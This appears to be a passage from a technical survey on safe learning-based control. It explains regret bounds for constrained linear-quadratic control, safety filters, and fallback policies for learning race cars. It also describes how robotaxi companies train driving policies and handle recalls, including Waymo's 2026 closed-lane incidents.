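The agent starts with a range for a, a range for b, and a controller that satisfies the constraint with a small margin. That margin must be at least b/log T, where T is the number of steps, which is about 0.07 degrees for a million steps.

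Suppose a and b are both between 0.9 and 1.1, and the noise is at most 2 degrees. The controller u = −x is then good enough, because the expected next state is (a − b)·x. Since x is never more than 3, the expected deviation is at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 degrees, which leaves a margin of 0.4.

The margin allows the agent to experiment by adding small random amounts to the control. According to Schiffer and Janson, assuming that such a controller exists is, for long runs, only slightly stronger than assuming that the problem can be solved at all. But small experiments are slow, and with test inputs of 0.07 the agent needs about 190 times as many steps as with inputs of 1. The regret bounds leave out this factor, because it grows only with the square of log T.

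### What the agent is compared with

Even when a and b are known, there is no formula for the best safe controller, so regret has to be measured against the best controller of a simpler kind. Earlier papers used safe linear controllers for this comparison, which always set u = −K·x and never break the constraint.

This is often a weak standard, because an algorithm could meet it and still waste a lot of energy. With normally distributed noise, the only safe linear controller has K = a/b, which cancels the whole deviation at every step. In the example, its cost is 3 per step, compared with 2 for the best controller without a constraint.

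Schiffer and Janson compare their algorithm with *truncated* linear controllers, which use u = −K·x whenever that is safe and otherwise use the control that puts the expected next state exactly on the limit. With K = 0.5, such a controller has a cost of only slightly more than 2 per step in the example.

Truncated controllers can also treat the two limits differently. Suppose the expected temperature may be up to 4 degrees too warm but only 1 degree too cold, with noise of at most 2 degrees. The lower limit restricts a safe linear controller to leaving at most a third of any deviation uncorrected, while the upper limit alone would allow two thirds. A truncated controller can leave two thirds most of the time and cool or heat more strongly only when needed to stay within the limits.

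### The algorithm

The algorithm in the 2024 paper by Schiffer and Janson works as follows. The number ν determines how long the agent experiments.

1. For the first 1/ν² steps, the agent follows its initial controller, but tosses a coin each time and adds or subtracts 1/log T.
2. It estimates a and b by least squares. In other words, it looks for the values that make the sum of (next x − a·x − b·u)² over all past steps as small as possible, with a small penalty on large values.
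3. It calculates the error bound ε, which sets the size of the confidence set around the two estimates.
4. It finds the controller that would be best if the estimates were exactly right, which is certainty equivalence.
5. At each step, it works out the highest and lowest controls that are safe for every a and b in the confidence set. If the controller's choice is outside this range, the agent clips it, which means using the nearest end of the range instead.
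6. Each time the total number of steps has doubled, it returns to step 2.

In a run of a million steps with ν = 0.01, the agent experiments for 10,000 steps and then calculates only seven estimates.

Clipping creates the back-off. Suppose the room is 3 degrees too warm and the estimates of a and b happen to be exactly right. The agent doesn't know this, so it cools more than necessary:

| Error bound ε | Control | Expected deviation at the next step |
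|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | −2.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | −2.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | −2.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.167 | −3.00 | 0.00 |

If ε is any larger, no control is safe for every possible a and b. Cooling that is enough for some values would make the room too cold for others. So the agent has to rely on its initial controller until its estimates are fairly accurate.

Dean and colleagues found a similar threshold in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*. They simulated an object whose control input changed its speed, with limits on position, speed and input. When the model's errors were 0.05 or more, their method found no controller it could guarantee was safe. At 0.03 or less, the controller it found was close to optimal.

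### Why regret grows as T^(2/3)

An estimate's error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of measurements, so after 1/ν² steps of experimenting the error is about ν, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each of these steps adds a bounded amount to the regret, so together they add about 1/ν².

Afterwards, the agent incurs extra cost for two reasons. Its controller is the best one for slightly wrong values of a and b, which adds at most about ν to the cost per step. Clipping also changes the control by about ν, as the table shows.

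A small shift in the control has little effect later. If the agent makes the room 0.05 degrees cooler than planned, the difference halves to 0.025 degrees at the next step and halves again at the one after. If the controller brings the temperature to the same limit in both cases, the difference disappears at once. The loss from each shift is therefore about as large as the shift itself.

Over the whole run, this gives

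regret ≈ 1/ν² + T·ν + √T

The last term covers luck, because the actual cost of a run differs from its expected cost by about √T. For a million steps, it is 1,000. The other two terms depend on ν:

| ν | Experiments (1/ν²) | Later steps (T·ν) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| 0.03 | 1,100 | 30,000 | 31,100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.003 | 111,000 | 3,000 | 114,000 |

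The best ν is of order T^(−1/3), which makes regret of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million steps. The same trade-off arose for Safe-LUCB when the best action had no slack.

Without a safety constraint, the agent would do much better, because the loss from an error of ν is only about ν², as in the fuel example. The total becomes

regret ≈ 1/ν² + T·ν²

which is smallest when ν is T^(−1/4). Both terms are then √T, or 1,000 for a million steps.

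Mania and colleagues obtain this rate in any number of dimensions with a slightly different method. Their agent adds random test inputs to every control and gradually makes them smaller. If the test inputs have variance σ², they add about T·σ² to the total loss. The error of the estimates is about 1/(σ√T), and the resulting loss is T times the square of this, or 1/σ². The smallest possible sum of the two losses is again about √T. No algorithm can achieve a better rate. This also holds for problems with a safety constraint, because they include the case where the limits are too loose to have any effect.

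### Earlier results for constrained systems

Schiffer and Janson credit two earlier papers with regret of order T^(2/3) under safety constraints. Both cover systems with many dimensions, but they require bounded noise and compare the agent only with safe linear controllers.

In the first, Dean and colleagues add bounded random noise to a controller designed to remain safe despite it. Their main theorem shows that the extra cost of the controller the agent can design afterwards shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of learning steps, apart from the loss caused by tightening the constraints. If that loss shrinks at the same rate, an agent that learns for T^(2/3) steps and then uses the new controller has regret of order T^(2/3).

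In the second paper, *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021), the agent improves its controller during a single run without restarting the system. The run consists of episodes, each twice as long as the last. In an episode of a million steps, the agent uses test inputs for only 10,000 steps.

Why doesn't it use small test inputs all the time, as Mania and colleagues' agent does? Without a constraint, test inputs of size σ cost only about σ² per step, because their ups and downs nearly cancel out. With a binding constraint, the agent has to stay further from the limit in case a test input pushes it the wrong way. This extra back-off costs about σ per step. The regret of an agent that never stopped experimenting would then be about

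T × (σ + 1/(σ√T))

which is at best of order T^(3/4), or roughly 32,000 for a million steps. Li and colleagues reduce it to 10,000 by restricting the tests to short phases, after which the agent can move closer to the limit again.

The constraint therefore makes both halves of learning more expensive in the same way:

| | Loss per step from test inputs of size σ | Loss per step from errors of size ε |
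|---|---|---|
| No binding constraint | about σ² | about ε² |
| Binding constraint | about σ | about ε |

Two controllers may each be safe when used permanently, but switching from one to the other can break the constraint, because the state still reflects the old controls. Li and colleagues' agent therefore moves gradually from the old controller to the new one, through a third that is safe under both the old and the new confidence sets. Schiffer and Janson's agent can switch immediately because it checks every control separately.

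### How staying safe can speed up learning

So far, the constraint has only made learning harder, but Schiffer and Janson found that clipping can also provide information that the agent would otherwise have to get from experiments.

Consider an agent that always uses u = −K·x. The next state is then

next x = (a − b·K)·x + w

However long the agent runs, it can learn only the number a − b·K from its data. If K is 0.5, for example, the data look the same whether a and b are both 1 or a is 2 and b is 3, because half of each deviation remains in both cases. But the agent needs to tell these cases apart, because the best controller and the safe range of controls depend on a and b separately.

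Without a constraint, the agent can separate a and b only by departing from the rule, which is why it needs test inputs. Under a constraint, it departs from the rule whenever it clips. When the room is 1 degree too warm, the agent uses a control of −0.5. When the room is 3 degrees too warm, the rule would give −1.5, but safety requires −2. Let y₁ and y₂ be the average temperatures that follow these two situations. Apart from noise,

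y₁ = a − 0.5·b
y₂ = 3·a − 2·b

Two equations are enough for two unknowns, and the solution is

a = 4·y₁ − y₂ and b = 6·y₁ − 2·y₂

With y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 1, both are 1, as they should be. If the agent had used −1.5 in the second situation, the second equation would have been three times the first and added no information.

The noise in y₁ and y₂ makes these results uncertain. If the noise has variance 1 and each average uses n measurements, the error in b is about 6.3/√n, so 10,000 measurements for each average reduce it to about 0.06 without any experiments.

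Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration". It is free because the agent is compared with the best truncated controller, which also has to clip. The agent performs worse than that controller only because of its back-off, and it also gains the information.

In the example, the agent clips when the room is more than about 2 degrees from the target. With normal noise of variance 1, this happens in about 8% of steps. The number of informative steps therefore grows in proportion to t, the number of steps so far, and the error shrinks as 1/√t. Since the loss per step is about as large as the error, the total loss over T steps is of order √T. ROFUL had the same order of loss because its ordinary actions also kept providing information about the limit.

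Compare the three cases for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| | Final error | Final loss per step | Order of total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.03 | error² = 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Constraint, information only from initial experiments | 0.01 | error = 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Constraint, information also from clipping | 0.001 | error = 0.001 | 1,000 |

An agent that frequently clips learns a and b much more accurately than an unconstrained agent would. However, the same estimation error adds more to its regret. These two effects balance, so regret grows at the same rate as without a constraint.

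The argument that safety constraints limit exploration still holds here. The agent needs an initial controller and a period of small experiments, and regret doesn't count the performance that even the best safe controller loses because of the constraint.

### Large and small noise

The agent can learn from clipping only if it clips often enough, which depends on the noise. The 2024 paper proves regret of order √T for noise that has a fixed probability of carrying the state across the whole safe range to a point where the agent has to clip. For other noise, it proves regret of order T^(2/3).

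The 2025 paper removes this gap for truncated linear controllers by treating large and small noise separately. The agent experiments for √T steps, or 1,000 in a run of a million, and estimates a and b with an error of about T^(−1/4), or 0.03. It then uses these estimates to work out which case applies.

In the example, suppose the noise is never more than w̄ and the agent uses a K of 0.5. A long run of worst-case noise would drive the temperature to 2·w̄ degrees from the target, because half of each deviation remains and w̄ is added every time. The expected deviation at the next step would then be w̄, so the dividing line is w̄ = 1. If w̄ is at most 1, the expected deviation never exceeds the limit of 1, and the constraint isn't binding.

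When the noise is small (w̄ is below 1 or only slightly above it), the agent uses the best unconstrained controller and clips its actions when necessary to satisfy the constraint. Estimation errors add regret roughly proportional to their square, about 1/√T per step, so total regret over T steps is about √T.

Clipping adds little to this. Suppose w̄ is 1.03. The expected temperature is never more than 1 degree from the target, so the temperature can exceed 2 degrees only if the noise is between 1 and 1.03. That is unlikely because the interval is so narrow. In general, the agent clips with a probability of about T^(−1/4) per step, and clipping costs about T^(−1/4) each time. Over the whole run, this is

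T × T^(−1/4) × T^(−1/4) = √T

**Large noise.** If w̄ is further above 1, or the noise is unbounded, the agent uses the truncated controller and updates its estimates each time the number of steps doubles. Schiffer and Janson prove that, with high probability, the agent clips in at least a fixed share of steps. The error in its estimates then shrinks as 1/√t, and the losses again add up to order √T.

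To ensure frequent clipping, the agent replaces its least-squares estimate with nearby values, choosing those for which the best controller would leave the largest share of each deviation uncorrected. The temperature then varies more widely and reaches the limits more often. This is a mild form of deliberate exploration, and it reduces performance only slightly because all the values considered are close to the truth.

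Regret is therefore of order √T whatever the size of the noise, as long as very large noise values are as rare as in a normal distribution. For this problem, the proof rules out the difficult case, where the constraint binds often enough to add substantial regret but too rarely to teach the controller enough about the dynamics.

### What the theorem assumes

The most obvious gap between the theorem and a real machine is the length of the run. The theorem holds for "sufficiently large" T, and the proof isn't designed to keep the required T small. At one point it requires the estimates of a and b to be accurate to within 1/(log T)^46. With an error of T^(−1/4), this holds only if T is more than about 10^570. The figures for a million steps therefore illustrate how fast regret grows but don't predict the regret of an actual controller, which could be higher or lower.

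The agent also has to know the noise distribution, which it uses to decide between the two cases. An agent in a real building would have to estimate this distribution too, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in that estimate.

The algorithm also needs T in advance, since T determines how long it experiments. Schiffer and Janson expect that alternating between experiments and ordinary use, in periods of increasing length, would remove this requirement. Li and colleagues' algorithm already works this way.

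Another assumption is that the control has no limit of its own. In the example, the agent needs at least 2 units of cooling when the room is 3 degrees too warm. If the air conditioner can deliver only 1.5, clipping is impossible and the agent must act earlier. Schiffer and Janson suggest choosing a controller that satisfies slightly tighter limits on the state and the control. They expect this to give the same rates but leave the proof to later work.

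Regret also depends on the class of controllers the agent is compared with. Truncated linear controllers are better than safe linear ones, but the best safe controller of any kind could be better still. Schiffer and Janson leave open whether an agent can achieve regret of order √T, or even T^(2/3), relative to that controller.

### More than one dimension

A car approaching an obstacle has at least two state variables, its position and its speed. Braking changes the speed immediately but the position only later, so the car can't always correct its expected position in one step. This makes dead-end states possible again. Schiffer and Janson say it isn't clear how to define safety for such a system if the noise is also unbounded.

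They expect the T^(2/3) result to carry over to several dimensions if the agent plans with slightly tighter limits instead of clipping. The √T result is harder to extend, because clipping at one limit gives information about only some of the unknown quantities. They expect it to hold in one special case, where the system has as many controls as state variables, each control has an effect that the others can't reproduce, and the noise is large in every direction. The agent would then clip at every limit regularly and learn about all the unknown quantities.

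The algorithm by Hutchinson and colleagues that blends an optimistic policy with a safe one achieves √T regret in several dimensions without relying on clipping. The agent chooses its policies by planning how much the states and controls should vary. When the noise is normal, limiting the probability of a violation is equivalent to limiting the standard deviation. For example, if the temperature may be more than 3 degrees above the target in at most 1% of steps, its standard deviation must be at most 3/2.33 = 1.29 degrees.

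This turns the safety constraint into a simple condition on the variances, which a computer can handle efficiently even for large systems. The agent has to change plans slowly because the state's actual variation lags behind the planned variation. In a run of T steps, it moves only about 1/√T of the way to the new plan at each step, or 0.1% if T is a million.

Hutchinson and colleagues' result covers more dimensions than Schiffer and Janson's, but it is weaker in other ways. It compares the agent only with linear controllers, and it allows many more violations, since a 1% risk at each step permits 10,000 violations on average in a million steps. With high probability, Schiffer and Janson's agent never breaks its limit on the expected state, although noise can still push the actual state past that limit.

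Hutchinson and colleagues consider it unclear whether Schiffer and Janson's approach can be extended to several dimensions. They also leave open whether certainty equivalence, which works well without constraints, can achieve √T in several dimensions, as it can in one dimension if the agent clips. Nobody has yet shown that √T is possible in several dimensions when the constraint must hold for every possible disturbance, and T^(2/3) remains the best proven rate for that case.

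## Learning to drive in practice: test vehicles, simulation and public roads

Schiffer and Janson use the example of a car that learns about wind and friction as it drives. A few research vehicles have learned while driving, with a person or a cautious policy ready to take over. The robotaxis that carry passengers on public roads instead get their policies from recorded driving and simulation, although they still have to estimate some things during a trip.

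### A race car with a safe policy to fall back on

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let a small remote-controlled race car learn from its own driving. Their algorithm, SOOPER, needs a prior policy that is known to be safe at the outset but need not perform well. Engineers can train one in a simulator or from recorded driving, as long as the training is pessimistic. For their simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues varied properties such as friction and motor strength, and added a penalty wherever the variants' predictions differed. A policy trained this way avoids manoeuvres whose outcome depends on details that the simulator may have wrong.

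Like ActSafe, SOOPER limits the expected total cost of each episode. Before each action, the car calculates

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy

If the sum is below the limit, the car takes the action that its new policy proposes. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses.

Suppose the limit is 5 and the car has already incurred a cost of 2. The new policy selects a tight turn around an obstacle. The car's model predicts that making the turn and then following the prior policy would add a cost of 1.5, and the allowance for uncertainty adds 2. The total is 5.5, which exceeds the limit, so the prior policy takes over. After more episodes, the model is more accurate and the allowance falls to 1. The total is then 4.5, and the car may make the turn.

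Like SOOPER, a safety filter checks whether a fallback would still work after the next action. But SOOPER also tracks the cost incurred so far, so a car that has incurred little may enter states that the prior policy would avoid.

The new policy improves between episodes, inside a model that the car has learned from its own data, where crashes do no harm. An imagined run ends as soon as the real car would have to switch to the prior policy. The new policy then receives the lowest reward that the prior policy could plausibly earn from that point on. If this reward is 6 at a certain corner, a route that stays within the limit and earns 9 from there is better than one that triggers the switch. The new policy therefore learns to avoid the switch wherever it can do better without it. When Wendl and colleagues let imagined runs continue past the switch, safety costs stayed high in two simulated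 tasks, because the new policy received no signal that it was triggering the switch.

The new policy also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. ActSafe explores for a fixed number of episodes before it tries to earn any reward, whereas SOOPER pursues reward and information together. This allows Wendl and colleagues to bound the regret of the whole run, and not only the quality of the final policy. The bound is of order

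Γ^(7/2) · √N

where N is the number of episodes and Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. In a simulated task, the size of the bonus mattered. With a small one the agent explored too little to enlarge its safe region, and with a large one it gave up too much reward in the short term.

The proof requires constants that engineers can rarely supply, including a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the norm of the dynamics. It also assumes that the best safe policy stays strictly within the limit, if only by a tiny amount. The guarantee does not strictly apply to the experiments, because Wendl and colleagues used several neural networks as the model and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. As and colleagues did the same for ActSafe.

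### What the race car learned

The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and the policy set its steering and throttle 60 times a second. Delays in the controls and position tracking made the task harder. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Wendl and colleagues ran the experiment five times. After training, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as it did with the prior policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout.

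They then repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit. This still required a simulator, because the car was following the simulator-trained policy when it recorded those ten minutes.

A simulated version of the task is closer to the example of a road with unknown grip. Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy on a model that left out the interaction between tyres and ground, then let the car continue learning in one that included it. They compared SOOPER with three other algorithms on several simulated tasks, including this one. SOOPER met the limit in all of them and earned at least about as much reward as any other algorithm that met it.

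The car could touch a tyre and still stay within the limit. While the car is within a tyre's radius, its cost depends on its kinetic energy, so contact at 2 m/s has four times the cost of contact at 1 m/s, and a gentle touch adds very little. The limit also applies to the expected total cost, and the reported costs are averages over the five runs. A limit of this kind is reasonable for tyres in a test area but would not be for pedestrians.

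The prior policy also helped the agent learn. In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues compared it with a fallback that only brakes. Both kept the robot within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly with the braking fallback. Robots that learned from scratch had not mastered the task after 200 episodes. A company that already has a cautious driving policy therefore has a reason to use it as the fallback instead of an emergency stop.

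The agent seems able to stay safe even when its prior policy is somewhat flawed. Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. The prior policies had not encountered such errors in training, but costs stayed within the limits in every task. A larger allowance for uncertainty made the agent meet the limit more reliably but reduced its reward.

The experiment still differs from road driving because the car started afresh in every episode and its constraint limited a total instead of forbidding particular states. Schiffer and Janson's car would need to learn without resets and obey constraints on particular states, both of which Wendl and colleagues name as problems for later work.

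### A person or a filter as the safety net

*Learning to Drive in a Day*, a 2018 paper by Kendall and colleagues at the British company Wayve, describes a full-size car that also learned while driving. The car started with a random policy and learned to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road, using a single camera image as input. Its reward was the distance it travelled before the safety driver took control. With the better of two methods, it needed only about 15 minutes of driving.

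This car had no known-safe set. The safety driver served as the fallback policy, and the car learned that an action was bad when the driver intervened. This can work at low speed on an empty road, where a person has time to react. But the driver has to recognize each danger in time, which is the same weakness Cohen and colleagues saw in mentors who only veto actions.

A year later, *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) used a filter for the same purpose, though only in simulation. Five cars drove in a row on a straight road in congested traffic. The agent controlled the fourth car's acceleration to save fuel. It lost reward if it came within 3 m of the car in front or behind, and the filter had to keep both gaps above 2 m.

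The filter relied on a control barrier function, which is a number h that is positive on the safe side of the limit and zero at the limit itself. In a simplified version, h is the gap minus 2 m, and the filter requires

next h ≥ (1 − η) × present h

where η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1, the car may use up a tenth of its remaining margin in one step. That is 1 m when the gap is 12 m, but only 10 cm when the gap is 3 m. The car can therefore get ever closer to the limit without crossing it. If the proposed acceleration breaks the rule, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies it, after allowing for the model's error band.

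The agent started with a crude model of its own car, which ignored drag, and an inaccurate model of the drivers around it. With the filter, the gap between cars still never fell below 2 m. Without it, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training. Cheng and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, and one never found a good policy. It was still safe with the filter, so safety did not depend on whether the agent learned well.

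Cheng and colleagues also changed the starting point for each policy update. Suppose the agent proposes to drive into an obstacle and the filter steers around it. An ordinary algorithm would try to improve on the action the agent proposed, while theirs tries to improve on the action the car took. The agent then spends less time exploring actions the filter would reject. In another experiment, in which the agent had to balance a simulated pendulum, the filter no longer had to intervene by the end of training.

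The guarantee assumes that the designers can specify a set of states in which the car can always stay. Cheng and colleagues call this a significant assumption, because such sets are hard to compute. If the brakes are too weak to satisfy the rule, the filter can only minimize the violation.

### Training in a simulator and driving a real robot

In *CRLLK*, Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a lane-keeping policy in a simulator and then ran it on a Duckiebot, a small robot car with a camera. The policy did not learn while driving the real car. It had to travel as far as possible while keeping its average distance from the centre of the lane to at most 5 cm and its expected collision cost to at most 0.02 per episode, with each step in collision adding 1 to the cost.

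The training adjusts the penalties for deviations and collisions automatically, so engineers don't have to choose the weights by hand for each road layout. Gao and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, in which the weights are fixed. The table gives the results in the simulator, averaged over two training runs with 100 test episodes each:

| Policy | Distance from lane centre | Collision cost per episode | Reward for distance |
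|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted penalties, discrete actions | 6.6 cm | 0.17 | 69.0 |
| Adjusted penalties, continuous actions | 3.1 cm | 0.05 | 62.4 |
| Fixed penalties, discrete actions | 9.9 cm | 0.38 | 46.6 |
| Fixed penalties, continuous actions | 10.4 cm | 0.34 | 51.3 |

The policies with adjusted penalties travelled further and had lower collision costs, but neither met the collision limit. One exceeded it more than eightfold, in the same simulator it had trained in. The Duckiebot later drove smoothly on three real courses, one with obstacles. This shows that the policy can cope with real lighting and a real camera, but it isn't evidence that the robot would have met the limit.

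### How companies train driving policies

Companies that put cars on public roads also train their policies beforehand. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its method in December 2025 in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*. The policy learns in a simulator by reinforcement learning, while another model, the critic, judges its driving. The critic also searches recordings from Waymo's driverless cars for poor driving. Waymo creates better alternatives for those moments, trains the policy on them and tests the result in the simulator. It releases the new version to the cars only after a safety review.

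Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, a 2025 model, reasons in words about a traffic situation and plans a path. Nvidia first trained it to imitate examples of driving with written explanations, then improved it through reinforcement learning. Both stages took place before Nvidia tested the model on the road.

A policy can even learn without any human examples. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, also from 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy in simulated traffic where it controlled all the vehicles. It drove 1.6 billion km in training. Afterwards, still in simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

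None of these accounts describes a car that changes its policy while carrying passengers. For Waymo, a recall shows how a change reaches the cars. The company's own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States:

- On 18 May 2026, seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.
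- On 19 May, a company safety committee restricted freeway driving.
- On 8 June, after asking for more data, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall.
- On 16 June, Waymo began to update the software.
- On 25 June, it began to resume freeway driving.
- By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

It therefore took six weeks for the whole fleet to benefit from one day's mistakes, and people made the decisions along the way. An online learning agent could have changed its policy within seconds, but its passengers would then have been travelling with a policy that nobody had tested.

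### What simulation leaves unlearned

Training in a simulator removes the safety constraint on exploration, because an agent can crash without hurting anyone. Some agents in Li and colleagues' simulated driving experiments crashed thousands of times.

Safety still constrains exploitation, because the best policy in the simulator may be unsafe on the road if the simulator is wrong about something that safety depends on. For example, if every simulated road has a grip of 0.8 and the real road has 0.7, the car will drive 2 m/s too fast, just as it would if it had misjudged the grip on the road. If engineers vary the simulated grip between 0.3 and 0.9, a policy that can't distinguish these surfaces has to keep to 18.8 m/s on all of them, so the car still needs to estimate the grip while driving.

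Engineers also can't simulate a situation they haven't thought of. Recordings from the fleet help, but they come only from roads and conditions in which the company already lets its cars drive. The fleet therefore has the same gap in its data as a single agent that stays within its known-safe set.

A software update may not fix a known problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. All the affected cars received new software. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

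### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

Waymo's passenger service began using freeways in November 2025, according to Knutsson in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The seven Bay Area cases followed in May. Waymo updated its software, and Holt (2026) reported in late July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, that the cars were returning to freeways.

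The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, all at a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

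California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after a series of incidents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that, according to the department, these happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed earlier incidents in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes as the second halt of the year. By the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over a problem with closed lanes but was still working on a remedy.

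When the cars made these mistakes, they were following a policy that Waymo had trained and tested beforehand, not learning online. The incidents show that a policy can work well on familiar roads and still act unsafely when cones and signs change the road. They are not evidence that online learning is dangerous.

In its NHTSA filing, Waymo gave two possible causes for the spring incidents. The cars may have failed to recognize the construction zones, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the first case, the car is like the one that assumed a grip of at least 0.3 on an icy road. Its assumptions about what is possible are wrong, so an action it classifies as safe is not. In the second case, the car in effect treats the lane closure as a penalty to weigh against other dangers rather than as a constraint.

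The software update addressed both causes by improving recognition and giving construction zones a higher priority. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which is a form of pessimism. The incidents in October and November may have had different causes, but they show that the update did not cover every kind of closure.

Waymo says its cars have far fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, Claims Journal reports. Rivers cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo also said that the closed-lane incidents recorded in its November recall caused no collisions or injuries.

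A car with a low average crash risk can still have a serious problem in rare situations. If one mile in 100,000 passes through a closed lane, and the risk of a crash there is a hundred times as high as usual, the car's average risk rises by only about 0.1%. Judging safety by this average is like limiting expected total cost, because good driving elsewhere can make up for the closed lanes. California's regulator applied a standard closer to a limit at every step. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because construction workers were present in the zones the cars entered.

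Waymo reacted as an agent does when its known-safe set shrinks, by keeping its cars off freeways altogether. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeway service had been available in five of the company's operating areas. Waymo had responded similarly after 20 April, when, by its own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. The software could slow a car down and then let it drive into the water. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026).

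Waymo loses some rides by staying off freeways, and also the driverless data that might help it solve the problem. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company will continue testing with trained specialists. If the specialists can take control, they are the same kind of fallback as Wayve's safety driver in 2018.

### Measuring grip without slowing down

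A car can adapt even if its policy never changes. For example, the policy might be to drive at the highest speed from which the car can stop within 60 m at the lowest plausible grip. The car then speeds up when its measurements show that the grip is better than this lowest value. For quantities it estimates while driving, a robotaxi with a fixed policy therefore faces the same limits as Schiffer and Janson's car.

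Normal driving reveals little about grip, and a hard brake test is dangerous if another vehicle is close behind. In *Adaptive Vehicle Speed Control With Input Injections for Longitudinal Motion Independent Road Frictional Condition Estimation* (2011), Chen and Wang proposed a solution for cars that can control their front and rear wheels separately. The car applies extra braking at some wheels to test the road, while a controller adjusts the other wheels to maintain the intended speed. In a detailed vehicle simulation, the method estimated friction reliably, regardless of how the car was moving.

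Suppose each axle carries half of the car's weight. The car brakes its rear wheels with a force equal to 0.4 times the load on them, and drives its front wheels forward with the same force. The two forces cancel out, so the car keeps its speed and the driver behind doesn't have to react. If no tyre slips, μ is at least 0.4, and the car may go at 21.7 m/s instead of 18.8 m/s.

This test is safe in more situations than hard braking, but not in all. On a bend, the tyres also need grip for cornering. If the rear wheels lock, the car can spin, so the car should increase the braking force gradually and release the brakes at the first sign of slipping.

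### Testing what other drivers will do

A car also has to estimate the intentions of people around it. It usually does this by watching them, but it can also move in ways that prompt an informative response. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh et al., 2016) describes a car that plans movements to help determine whether a nearby driver is attentive or distracted. For example, it may edge towards the driver's lane, because an attentive driver is more likely to respond. In simulations and in a study with people at a driving simulator, the car estimated the driver's state better with such probes than by observation alone.

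Like a brake test, a probe has to be safe whatever its result. If a car edges over to learn whether another driver is paying attention, it must not depend on that driver to avoid a collision. A car with 0.8 m to spare on each side, for example, could move over by 0.4 m and stay well within its lane. It would learn more by crossing the line, because the other driver would have a stronger reason to react, but a distracted driver might hit it.

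Sadigh and colleagues' planner weighs the value of information against the car's other goals. Used alone, it could choose a risky probe if the expected information were valuable enough. A safety constraint would limit the car to probes that are safe even if the other driver does not react.

Sometimes a car can't probe at all. The second of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A car in that situation has to act on what it last saw and allow that the instructions may have changed.
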